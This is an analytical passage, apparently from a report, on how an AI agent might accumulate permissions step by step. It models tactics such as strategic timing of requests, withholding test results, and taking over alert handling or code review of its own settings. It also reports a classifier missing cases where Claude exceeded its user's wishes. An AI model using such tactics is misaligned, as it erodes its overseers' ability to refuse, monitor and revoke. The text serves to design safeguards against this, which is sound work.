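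An earlier refusal can also make people either less or more likely to agree to a later request. In *To comply or not comply*, an early follow-up experiment, callers asked people to answer a 30-question telephone survey. About 33% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 52% of those first asked to answer 8 questions and 22% of those first asked to answer 50, which was meant to be too many. But *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* replicated a 1975 experiment in which turning down an extreme request made people more likely to agree to a smaller one.

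The results probably differed because of who was asking. In the telephone experiment, the second request came from a different organisation. In the 1975 experiment, the same person made a smaller second request, which looked like a concession that deserved one in return. An AI agent makes every request itself, so it might do better by asking for too much first and then asking for less. Overseers therefore can't assume that only a series of growing requests will influence them.

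All these experiments involve strangers asking for favours, which is different from an agent asking for permission. In discussing the foot-in-the-door effect, *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* explains that people feel committed by a first act when they were free to refuse it and had no reason for it except goodwill. An engineer who lets an agent download packages because builds are failing has a reason other than goodwill. The paper also describes the opposite effect, in which a small act of support makes people do less afterwards.

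One approval can also reasonably lead to another if the agent used its first permission well. The engineers should ask whether the agent's record with the earlier permission is relevant to the new request. Six months of running tests without trouble is decent evidence for letting the agent run more tests, but poor evidence for letting it change the live system at night.

People may also fail to notice slow change. In laboratory experiments by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009), participants checked other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The checkers accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation grew over many rounds than when it arrived in one jump, at least partly because they failed to notice the gradual change. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had falsified data in four papers, which she denies. The 2009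 paper was not one of the four, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it without independent replication.

Estimating the pennies is also simpler than judging permissions, because every estimate is on the same scale. Going from reading logs to deploying code is a change in kind, so an engineer is less likely to overlook it. Spending limits and working hours are more like the pennies, because the agent can ask to raise them a little at a time. For these, showing the engineers the January figure next to the proposed one would help.

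### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

If small influences added up, an agent could make its overseers more receptive to its requests by slipping arguments for autonomy into everyday work. The best evidence on this comes from politics and is mostly reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, they told one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

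Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. For support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift further.

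These results are evidence against the idea that an agent could gradually soften its overseers with hints, but they are weaker evidence about the requests themselves. The hidden arguments did little partly because they seldom came up, and 40% of the people in that group never heard any. An engineer has to read and answer a permission request, so in this respect it is closer to the open conversation.

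Applying the 21-point figure to permissions would be a mistake, though. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because most people don't hold firm views on it, and they measured opinions immediately after the conversation. In a separate part of the experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it positively. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the difference had fallen to 0.101. Engineers also know their own systems and can check what the agent tells them.

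The biggest difference is that a political opinion can drift back, while a granted permission stays until somebody removes it, so the agent needs approval only once. The lack of any build-up in the experiment is therefore less reassuring than it first seems. Permissions can accumulate in a settings file even if nobody's attitude to AI has changed.

Participants partly noticed the hidden persuasion. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The engineers in the billing case would have less to notice, since each request is open and only the reason for its timing is hidden. But they have a dated record of every request, so they could check whether requests tend to arrive late in long sessions or just after good news.

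### Waiting for better evidence

An agent can benefit from staying silent even when its overseers understand exactly why it is silent. The static disclosure models described earlier cover what a sender reveals at one moment. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who learns more over time and must decide how much to reveal at each stage.

Their numerical example fits the billing company well. Suppose the agent wants to merge small code changes by itself, and there is a 50% chance that this would be safe. The engineers will approve if they are at least 72% confident that it is. The agent runs a private test in May that is right 75% of the time and another in June that is right 80% of the time. It announces in advance a rule for when it will recommend approval, and it follows that rule. The engineers know the rule and the tests' accuracy but don't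 see the results.

If the agent makes its recommendation in May, the probability of safety after a good result is 75%. This is just above the 72% needed for approval, so the agent can recommend approval after at most about 6% of bad results and still be convincing. The best rule for May gets it approval 53% of the time.

If it waits until June, it can do better:

| May result | June result | How often this happens | Chance that merging is safe | When the agent recommends approval |
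|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 32.5% | 92% | Always |
| Bad | Good | 17.5% | 57% | Always |
| Good | Bad | 17.5% | 43% | 78% of the time |
| Bad | Bad | 32.5% | 8% | Never |

Two good results give far more confidence than the engineers need, so the agent can also recommend approval in many weaker cases. Across all the cases where it recommends approval, the average chance of safety is exactly 72%. The engineers approve, and the agent gets its permission 64% of the time. The engineers aren't deceived, but they gain nothing on average, because at 72% approving is no better for them than refusing.

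An agent that waits goes without the permission for a month. In this example, complete silence in May is its best choice if getting permission in June is worth at least 95.5% as much to it as getting permission in May. A less patient agent would speak sooner. Arieli and colleagues also prove that if the sender's confidence moves up and down as a random walk, a sufficiently impatient sender reveals everything it knows in each period until the receiver says yes.

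The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be able to bind itself to a rule, the engineers must have no evidence of their own, and what the agent learns can't depend on whether they have approved. The company can easily break the second assumption by running the tests itself, or by asking to see the results instead of a recommendation. If the engineers saw the results, they would refuse after one good test and one bad one, so the agent couldn't get weak cases approved by giving them the same recommendation as strong ones.

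Timing can still matter when the engineers see every result as soon as it arrives. Suppose the agent can choose the day of the decision. If the May test is good, which happens half the time, the agent asks at once, and the engineers approve because they are 75% confident. If they had waited for June, they would have approved only after two good results, which happens 32.5% of the time. In the remaining 17.5% of cases, a bad June test follows the good May test, and the engineers' confidence drops to 43% after they have already given permission.

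The engineers were right to approve rather than refuse in May, because approval was worth slightly more to them. But if they can decide only once, waiting until June is worth more than four times as much to them as approving in May, ignoring any harm from a month's delay. They would do better still by approving in May and reconsidering in June.

### Fixed review dates

The company could consider requests only on a fixed day, such as the first Monday of each month, so that the agent can't choose the day. Seeing several requests together also makes it easier for the engineers to notice that two of them overlap or are dangerous in combination. If they review existing grants at the same meeting, they will also catch permissions that no longer look sound.

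An agent that knows when a review will happen can prepare for it, for example by putting off risky work until the week after. Occasional unannounced checks would make this harder. Reviewer fatigue can also return if a monthly meeting has to cover forty requests, so the company might limit the number considered per meeting and leave the rest for the next one.

Some requests can't wait for the monthly review. An agent fixing a billing bug, for example, may need the live logs that afternoon. The engineers could grant emergency access that ends automatically at the next review unless somebody makes a new case for keeping it. The agent would then have a reason to describe more of its requests as urgent, but it would gain at most a month of access each time.

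### Reviewing whole plans

The engineers could ask the agent in January for a plan of everything it expects to need by July, instead of waiting for requests. This is close to the full-menu comparison, and the agent could no longer gain by choosing when to raise each item. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans gives some hope that people would read such a plan critically, although each of those plans covers a single task rather than six months of permissions.

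The main weakness is that a truthful plan will be incomplete. In January, nobody knew about the March bug. If the engineers treat the plan as final, the agent can't do useful work that nobody foresaw, but if they allow additions, each one brings back the timing problem. A plan can also be so vague that it seems to permit things the engineers never considered.

People may also be reluctant to settle things in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them. That percentage is inflated because some of the people who would have refused had already chosen "never". Overall, though, this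 group still blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people who judged each action as it came.

A company that reviews plans should also record what a refusal means. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the engineers turn down full access to the live logs, they should say whether they would accept a copy without customers' names or want the agent to stay away from the logs altogether. Otherwise the agent can make a slightly different request a month later, and nobody could fairly say that it had ignored the engineers' answer.

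### Automated review

An automated reviewer is the most direct way to deal with human reviewers' fatigue, because it checks the hundredth request as carefully as the first. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent is trying to take, not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, however well it times its requests.

But an earlier yes can mislead software too. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because of a vague instruction and sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits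 outweighed its drawbacks. It later improved the classifier in other ways, and reports that the share missed in tests with artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The classifier also doesn't check every action. Claude Code applies its permission rules first, and although auto mode sets aside the very broad ones, actions allowed by narrow rules still skip the classifier. As an agent collects narrow grants, the classifier reviews less of what it does, so someone still has to review the list of grants itself.

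The process is also weak when the reviewer hands a decision back to a person. Claude Code does this after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The user may not have looked at the agent's work for hours. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that an automated reviewer had correctly referred to them. For the most harmful actions, having the software refuse outright is safer. Anthropic has it refuse to send code or secrets outside the company, which a user can allow only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

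Some researchers want the reviewer to learn what each user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicts whether a person would let an agent use a piece of their data. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and using even a few of a user's earlier decisions made them noticeably more accurate. This could spare users many permission prompts, but each early approval would also influence many later decisions that the user never sees. Wu and colleagues found that people often grant too much or too little, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness instead of a settled preference. A system that learned from an engineer's tired approvals would keep approving similar requests after the engineer had rested.

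Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the billing case, granting the agent's June request to undo failed releases at night would lead to such changes. Asking the engineer who slept through the alarm, on the morning after the outage, would be a poor way to follow that advice. It would be better to ask a few days later, when the engineers can also consider fixing the alarm.

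## Permissions that make later refusal harder

Most of the grants discussed so far change what the agent may do but leave the overseers just as able to refuse its next request. Some also weaken that ability. They may reduce what the overseers can see, make the company depend on the agent's work, or give the agent part of the reviewing.

### How a grant can weaken the overseers

Suppose the billing system sends the engineers 400 alerts a week, nearly all of them duplicates, and the agent asks to close the duplicates. The request is reasonable, and the agent may do the job well. But when it later asks to deploy at night, the engineers will judge its record partly by an alert history it has edited. If it wrongly closed a few alerts about its own changes, they probably won't find out. The company can avoid this by keeping every alert in a log the agent can't change and letting the agent shorten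 only the list people read.

Dependence builds more slowly. Suppose the agent asks to take over the company's release scripts, which nobody enjoys maintaining. It rewrites them over several months, and the engineer who knew the old ones moves to another team. The engineers can still refuse the next permission the agent requests, but if the new scripts need it, refusing will stop all releases until somebody learns how the scripts work.

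Some companies already rely on agents this heavily. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

It is less clear how much ability people lose. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. That put them roughly where they would have been if they had never used the agent, but one follow-up task can't show the effect of a year of reliance.

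Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect worse effects over longer periods. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from tasks like essay writing, so it supports the worry but doesn't measure the effect on people who supervise agents.

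The agent might also ask to review small code changes because the queue is long. If those changes include edits to the settings file, the agent now helps decide its own permissions. The request may still be well justified, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

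A copy of the agent may share its bias toward wider autonomy, as may an opposing advocate built from the same model. The company could still let the agent review ordinary changes, as long as people decide on any change to its permissions, its monitoring or the reviewer itself.

### Bargaining over bargaining power

States face a related problem when they bargain over land, because land makes its owner stronger in the next round of bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states, here called North and South, that divide a territory between them. In each period North sets the border, and South either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states, and the winner keeps the whole territory for good. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period.

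South will accept a small loss if fighting would cost it more, even counting the weaker position it will be in next time. North takes exactly as much as South will tolerate, and in the next period it can do the same again. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, North gains a slice in each period of size

c(1 − δ)²

c is South's cost of war, as a multiple of the whole territory's yield in one period, and δ is the weight South gives the next period relative to this one. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory. If the territory starts out equally divided, South loses its entire half in 50 periods without a war.

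South resists harder because it knows that land brings power. If land had no effect on military strength, North would take 10% at once and then stop. When land does affect strength, North needs ten periods to take the same 10%, but then keeps taking more.

The long-run result depends on how much extra land strengthens a state. Suppose each additional 1% of the territory adds only half a percentage point to a state's chance of winning. A side that gives up land then keeps most of its strength, so it soon reaches a point where it would rather fight than give up more. With the same costs as before, the division settles at 70% for North and 30% for South from almost any starting point, with North getting more because it makes the offers.

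Now suppose each additional 1% of the land adds two percentage points. A small lead then grows, and the side that starts behind ends up with little or nothing. North takes everything if it starts with more than 40%. If it starts with less, it has to keep appeasing South until it holds only about 10%.

Concessions can also fail altogether. Some land, such as high ground overlooking a border, gives its owner a sudden jump in strength. The side that holds it may go to war rather than hand it over, even though both sides would be better off if the other side could commit to asking for nothing more. Fearon finds the same danger when land can be handed over only in fixed pieces and a state cares enough about the future.

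Some of this applies to an agent and its overseers. South's losses from war resemble what the company loses by refusing the agent, which grows as the company comes to depend on it. South's impatience resembles pressure to ship the next release. The effect of land on strength resembles the effect of one grant on the overseers' ability to refuse the next. Permission to download packages hardly weakens that ability, but permission to edit the settings file is more like the high ground, so the engineers have good reason to refuse it outright.

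But the overseers begin with full authority and the agent with none. North can move the border by itself, leaving South to fight or accept, while an agent's request has no effect until somebody approves it. Fearon conjectures that when both sides must agree to any change, a border will last if neither side would rather fight than live with it, because the side that would lose from a change can veto it. An ordinary approval process is much closer to this case. The states are also dividing a fixed amount of land, whereas the engineers gain from many of the permissions they grant.

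So the model is a poor guide to January, when engineers who refuse a request lose only the benefit it would have brought. It becomes more relevant if they later can't release software, monitor the live system or review code without the agent.

*Salami Tactics*, a study of how states expand by small steps, makes the difference in consent even clearer. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) finds that such steps appeal most to a state under five conditions:

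- its rival would pay a high price for retaliating
- the rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the step
- the step itself is cheap
- the state can calm its rival's fears of further steps
- the state expects more gains to follow

Maass's main historical case is the American annexation of Florida. The United States annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and the one around Mobile in 1813, while Spain was too weak to risk a war. These were faits accomplis, changes made without the other side's prior consent, whereas a permission request seeks consent first. The comparison is still useful for the first two conditions, because a company that depends on an agent will find it harder both to punish the agent by withdrawing its permissions and to return to the way things were.

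### Refusing a good first step

Overseers who see this coming may turn down a request that is good in itself. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this kind of decision in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, an elite rules through an absolute monarchy. The elite would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least. An elite that cares enough about the future therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, while an impatient one accepts a constitutional monarchy for the benefits it gets before democracy arrives.

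*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) applies similar reasoning to groups that can vote to change their own voting rule.

For example, letting the agent rewrite the release scripts might benefit the company by 2 units. The agent then asks for production credentials, which the new scripts need. Granting them would leave the company 5 units worse off because of the added risk, but by then refusing would leave it 8 units worse off, because it would have to stop releases while its engineers relearned the work.

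| The company's decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse the rewrite | 0 |
| Grant the rewrite, refuse the credentials | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Grant both | 2 − 5 = −3 |

An engineer who looks only at the first request compares 2 with 0 and approves it. When the second request arrives, approving it is the right choice, since −3 is better than −6. An engineer who looks ahead sees that approving the first request will in practice lead to approving the second. The choice is then between 0 and −3, so this engineer refuses the rewrite.

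Both approvals pass the in-context test, yet the company ends up worse off than it started. The summation objection doesn't rule this out, because the loss occurs between the two requests. The company's position falls by 8 as it loses the ability to make releases without the agent, and the second approval recovers only 3 of that.

Refusing a first request because of what the agent might ask for next also gives up benefits, since many agents would never make the second request. Suppose the company faces this decision with ten agents and can't tell which of them would go on to ask for credentials. If five would, granting all ten rewrites brings a gain of 10 from the well-behaved agents and a loss of 15 from the others, so refusing everyone is better, even though it gives up the gain of 10. If only three would ask, granting all ten brings a gain of 14 and a loss of 9, so refusing everyone leaves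 the company 5 worse off. If four would ask, the two policies do equally well.

An overseer who refuses any request that might lead to a bad outcome will lose a lot of useful work, and a well-behaved agent can't easily prove that it deserves an exception. The agent could help by writing scripts that run without credentials and that the engineers can maintain themselves. The company could also require such scripts as a condition of granting permission.

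### What keeps revocation cheap

One reply is that permissions differ from territory because the engineers can let them expire or take them back. If the engineers can do this easily, they don't have to refuse good requests for fear of what might follow.

The company in the example can tolerate some cost of revocation. The engineers would refuse the credentials if doing so cost less than 5, and the company would come out ahead even with an agent that asked for them if refusing cost less than 2. Suppose the company spends 0.5 on keeping two engineers practised at making releases by hand, and this lowers the cost of refusing from 8 to 1. The company then ends up 0.5 ahead with an agent that asks for credentials and 1.5 ahead with one that doesn't, so in both cases it does better than if it had refused the rewrite.

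Somebody must first have the power to revoke a permission. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a formal system in which an agent can gain autonomy only through a joint step by the whole team, while a supervisor can withdraw it alone. The proof holds only if the supervisor's own rule for accepting changes permits the withdrawal. The system doesn't guarantee this, so its designer has to prove it separately or build an independent way to revoke autonomy. The billing company could easily run into this problem. If removing a line from the settings file requires a code review, and the agent does the code reviews, the agent can delay the loss of its own permission.

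Revocation must also cover everything the agent has started or shared. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an operator cancels a task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit. The task can still take effect because a queue on another machine accepted a job before the operator acted. Scheduled tasks and credentials that the agent passed to other programs can also outlast the agent.

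In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority. The system stopped the action when it also blocked it at the service that would carry it out. Shutting down every program the agent used would go too far, since some may also be doing work that somebody else authorised. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act inside a person's online accounts, likewise argues that revocation should cancel credentials and stop pending work but leave the account intact.

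Expiry dates help because a permission ends unless somebody renews it. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to put time limits on an agent's roles, tokens or approvals while keeping its identity stable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work that people can easily undo, and permissions adjusted to the risk for high-stakes work. This division seems sensible, since renewing every minor permission each month would soon overburden the engineers.

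People can renew permissions as carelessly as they grant them. tianpan.co's *The Day-One Permissions Nobody Revoked on Day Ninety* (2026) points out that if nobody recorded why the agent needed a permission, the next engineer can't tell whether anything still depends on it, and so renews everything. The company could record the reason for each grant and what should happen when the grant ends. It could also issue a credential only for a particular task and cancel it when the task is done.

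Neither method restores lost skills. If the agent's access to the release scripts expires in July but nobody else understands them, the engineers will renew it for the same reason they granted the credentials. The expiry date gives them a chance to refuse but doesn't make refusing easier. Similarly, taking away the agent's permission to close alerts won't bring back alerts that nobody stored.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate people through oversight work and preserve their skills in the subject. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research, at short notice, to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, work on it would pause until they could. If one piece of work in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a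 leading AI lab, and the proposal is meant for those labs rather than ordinary software companies.

As a simpler test, a smaller company could make a release without the agent every few months and record how long it takes. This directly measures how much refusal would slow the team down. If the team can't manage the release, the engineers should fix that before considering another request for a permission that their releases would come to depend on.

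## Human precedents in courts, device approval and planning law

People also ask for permission one step at a time, and some choose their steps carefully. Courts, medical regulators and planning authorities have dealt with this for decades. In each case it matters who chose the order, whether each step was valid, whether the decision-maker would have refused all the steps together if asked at the start, and how the institution responded.

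### Choosing which cases a court decides

Judges follow earlier rulings, so a party that influences which disputes reach judgment also influences the law. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, argued that this favours "repeat players", such as insurance companies and prosecutors. A repeat player can settle cases likely to produce a rule unfavourable to it and fight those likely to produce a favourable one. An accident victim who will never be in court again has little reason to care about the rule and will usually accept a settlement.

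One of Galanter's examples comes from a study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. The extra $30,000 would pay off if a favourable ruling saved it $1,000 in each of more than thirty later disputes. Manufacturers could also settle whenever the facts favoured the dealer.

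If the facts favour the manufacturer in fifty of a hundred such disputes and it settles the other fifty, the judges see only cases it deserves to win. They may decide every case correctly and still produce rules that they wouldn't have chosen if they had seen all hundred.

It is less clear how much choosing cases matters in practice. According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, a large body of research confirms that repeat players do relatively well in court. But they also tend to have more money and more experienced lawyers, so their success doesn't prove that choosing cases was the reason.

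According to Galanter, US government lawyers appealed only a tenth of the defeats they could have taken to the Supreme Court, while their opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, compared with about two-thirds for appellants in general, so being selective seems to have raised its success rate only slightly. These figures don't show whether its victories produced more useful rules.

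Courts can do little about which disputes reach a ruling, because they can't make people continue a dispute they have settled. But judges can rule narrowly, so that one favourable decision decides less of the next case.

### The cases that led to Brown v. Board of Education

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, acted as a repeat player on behalf of people who might otherwise have gone to court only once. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation if the separate facilities were equal. In 1929 the NAACP received a grant for a legal campaign whose targets included unequal school funding. Its lawyers hoped that early victories would help them challenge *Plessy* itself later, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute (2024).

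*NAACP v. Jim Crow*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, explains how the NAACP's lawyers chose the order of their cases. In 1931 the lawyer Nathan Margold advised against a blanket attack on school segregation because it would provoke "intense opposition, ill-will and strife". He proposed challenging the unequal funding of Black and white schools instead. Charles Hamilton Houston, who took over in 1933, added graduate and professional schools as targets. There were fewer of them to sue, many states had none for Black students, and integrating them would cause less public anger. Judges had also been to law school and could tell a good one from a bad one.

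The first major victory concerned Donald Murray, a well-qualified applicant whom the University of Maryland's law school rejected because he was Black. The state offered scholarships to study elsewhere but had set aside only enough for fifty students, and 380 people asked for application forms within 17 days. Maryland's highest court ordered the university to admit Murray and did not question *Plessy*.

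In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Supreme Court compared the University of Texas law school with a new one the state had opened for Black students. It considered books and teachers, as well as reputation and the influence of former students, which Texas couldn't create by spending more. Four years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court relied heavily on this reasoning when it ruled that separate schools were "inherently unequal".

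The NAACP's lawyers planned this sequence, and each case rested on a real injustice. A court would very probably have refused to end segregation in 1931. Even in 1950, the NAACP asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Plessy*, and the court decided the case without doing so. The lawyers therefore won in steps what they could not have won at once. But segregation was as wrong in 1931 as in 1954, and a court would have been wrong to refuse to end it. So planning the order of the cases can't be enough to make a sequence objectionable.

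The NAACP also hid very little from the judges. Its opponents had lawyers in every case, who could warn the court where the argument was heading. Most importantly, the Supreme Court had to decide the whole question in *Brown*, with the earlier cases in front of it. That is close to the benchmark for the billing company, which is what the engineers would approve in July after seeing the full list. The billing agent could meet the same standard by telling the engineers where its requests were leading and asking them to decide on the total.

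The order of the cases was only one reason for the result. Attitudes to race had changed by the end of the Second World War, and the US government supported the NAACP in *Sweatt*. Margold and Houston both saw that winning equal facilities early might make it harder to end segregation, and after *Sweatt* some supporters were reluctant to abandon a campaign that was improving Black schools. An agent that asks for a narrow permission first takes a similar risk, because the engineers may decide it needs nothing more.

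### The ancestry of a hip implant

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear many medical devices without a clinical trial. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called a predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate in the same way, and so on back to devices sold before Congress created the system in 1976.

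Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one of these chains in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2013. The implant was DePuy's ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices.

The chain led back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), these had gone out of use long before 2008 because their recipients were much more likely to need repeat surgery than patients with other hips. The ASR XL also combined three features that had appeared only separately in its predicates.

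In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled it worldwide that year. By then about 93,000 people had received one of the two versions of the ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. DePuy later agreed to a US settlement. Its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, valued the settlement at about $2.5 billion, based on an estimated 8,000 patients, in *DePuy Announces U.S. Settlement Agreement to Compensate ASR Hip System Patients*.

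Each clearance could be valid under the FDA's rule and still lead to a bad result. If the first device in a chain is poor, a later device can be just as good as its predicate and still be unsafe. Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a modest test to detect. After seven generations the failure rate is about 41% higher than at the start, and after thirty it is more than four times as high. Comparing the newest device directly with the oldest would reveal the change.

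The combination of features is a separate problem, like granting an agent three permissions that are much more dangerous together than apart. The FDA might well have refused the ASR XL if it had gone through the full approval process, which requires clinical data. Ardaugh and colleagues thought a trial might have revealed the high rate of repeat surgery, though nobody can be sure.

DePuy chose which earlier devices to cite, but the published ancestry gives no sign that any company planned the chain of clearances. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe the general pattern as a cycle in which repeated small changes can eventually produce a very different device. They found signs of this cycle in a surgical robot's ancestry, which included 50 devices from 15 product categories.

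Such chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Their clearances traced back through 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes sold before 1976. About 16% of the new meshes had an ancestor that its maker had recalled for flaws in its design or materials. The clearance system made it hard to tell whether the new meshes shared those flaws.

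The FDA was slow to change the rule for metal-on-metal hips. Congress had always intended high-risk devices to go through full approval, and in 1990 it told the agency to set a schedule for this. In 2001 an expert panel recommended keeping metal-on-metal hips in the highest-risk class. But manufacturers could keep using the easier route until the FDA issued *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), forty years after the original law and six years after the recall. No metal-on-metal total hip is now approved for sale in the United States, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*.

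The delay came partly from the law as well as from a failure to notice. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the law required it to approve devices that cited an eligible predicate, unless the agency or a court had ordered the older device off the market. A voluntary recall by the manufacturer didn't disqualify a predicate. The FDA still clears many other devices because they are similar to older ones. It published draft guidance on choosing better predicates in September 2023, but in February 2026 it still listed the topic as "under construction".

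### Splitting a project to avoid review

Environmental rules often require a review only for projects above a certain size, which gives developers a reason to split large projects. If the threshold is 50 hectares, ten neighbouring sites of 45 hectares can cover 450 hectares without a review. This can happen because one developer splits a large site or because ten landowners each develop their own.

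The leading European case, *Commission v Ireland* (1999), was mainly about the second situation. A 1985 directive required countries to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland set thresholds for assessing activities such as forestry and peat extraction. According to The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment*, the European Commission objected that these thresholds were too high and ignored the combined effect of small projects in the same area.

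The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, holding that countries must not let developers get round the directive by splitting projects. It added that if a country ignores cumulative effects, all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they do significant damage.

The principle still applies under the current directive, which dates from 2011 and was amended in 2014. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a guide to the court's rulings, has a section on splitting and cumulative effects. The principle is still difficult to apply, and more than 25 years after the judgment, Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025) again examined where Ireland should set its thresholds.

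In the leading American case, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company divided an upgrade along about 200 miles of continuous pipeline into four projects and applied for their approval in 2010 and 2011, according to Hunton's *DC Circuit Invalidates FERC Approval of Natural Gas Pipeline*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed the third project by itself and found no significant environmental impact. That project accounted for 265 of the 628 acres of forest to be cleared for the whole upgrade, according to JD Supra's *Tennessee Gas Decision*.

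Environmental groups challenged the approval in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al v. FERC* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). FERC defended reviewing the projects separately by arguing that each one increased the pipeline's capacity, according to ELR's summary of the case (2014). The court rejected this defence and held that FERC should have considered the projects together because they were connected, close in time and dependent on each other.

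Judge Brown pointed out in a separate opinion that several of the projects were already complete by the time of the ruling, so the decision could achieve little beyond a more thorough study of their combined effects.

The case shows that dividing the work reduced scrutiny, but not that it got the company more than FERC would have granted at once. American law requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't forbid them to approve a harmful project, so FERC might have approved the whole upgrade.

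American rules on reviewing projects as a whole have since become weaker. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations the court had relied on. That year, the Supreme Court also told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to give agencies wide discretion over how much a review should cover.

A rule against splitting probably wouldn't catch the agent in the billing case, because each of its permissions is useful on its own, unlike the pipeline projects, which were parts of one line. A rule about cumulative effects would work better, because the engineers could apply it without proving that the requests belonged to a single plan.

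### How well the precedents fit an AI agent

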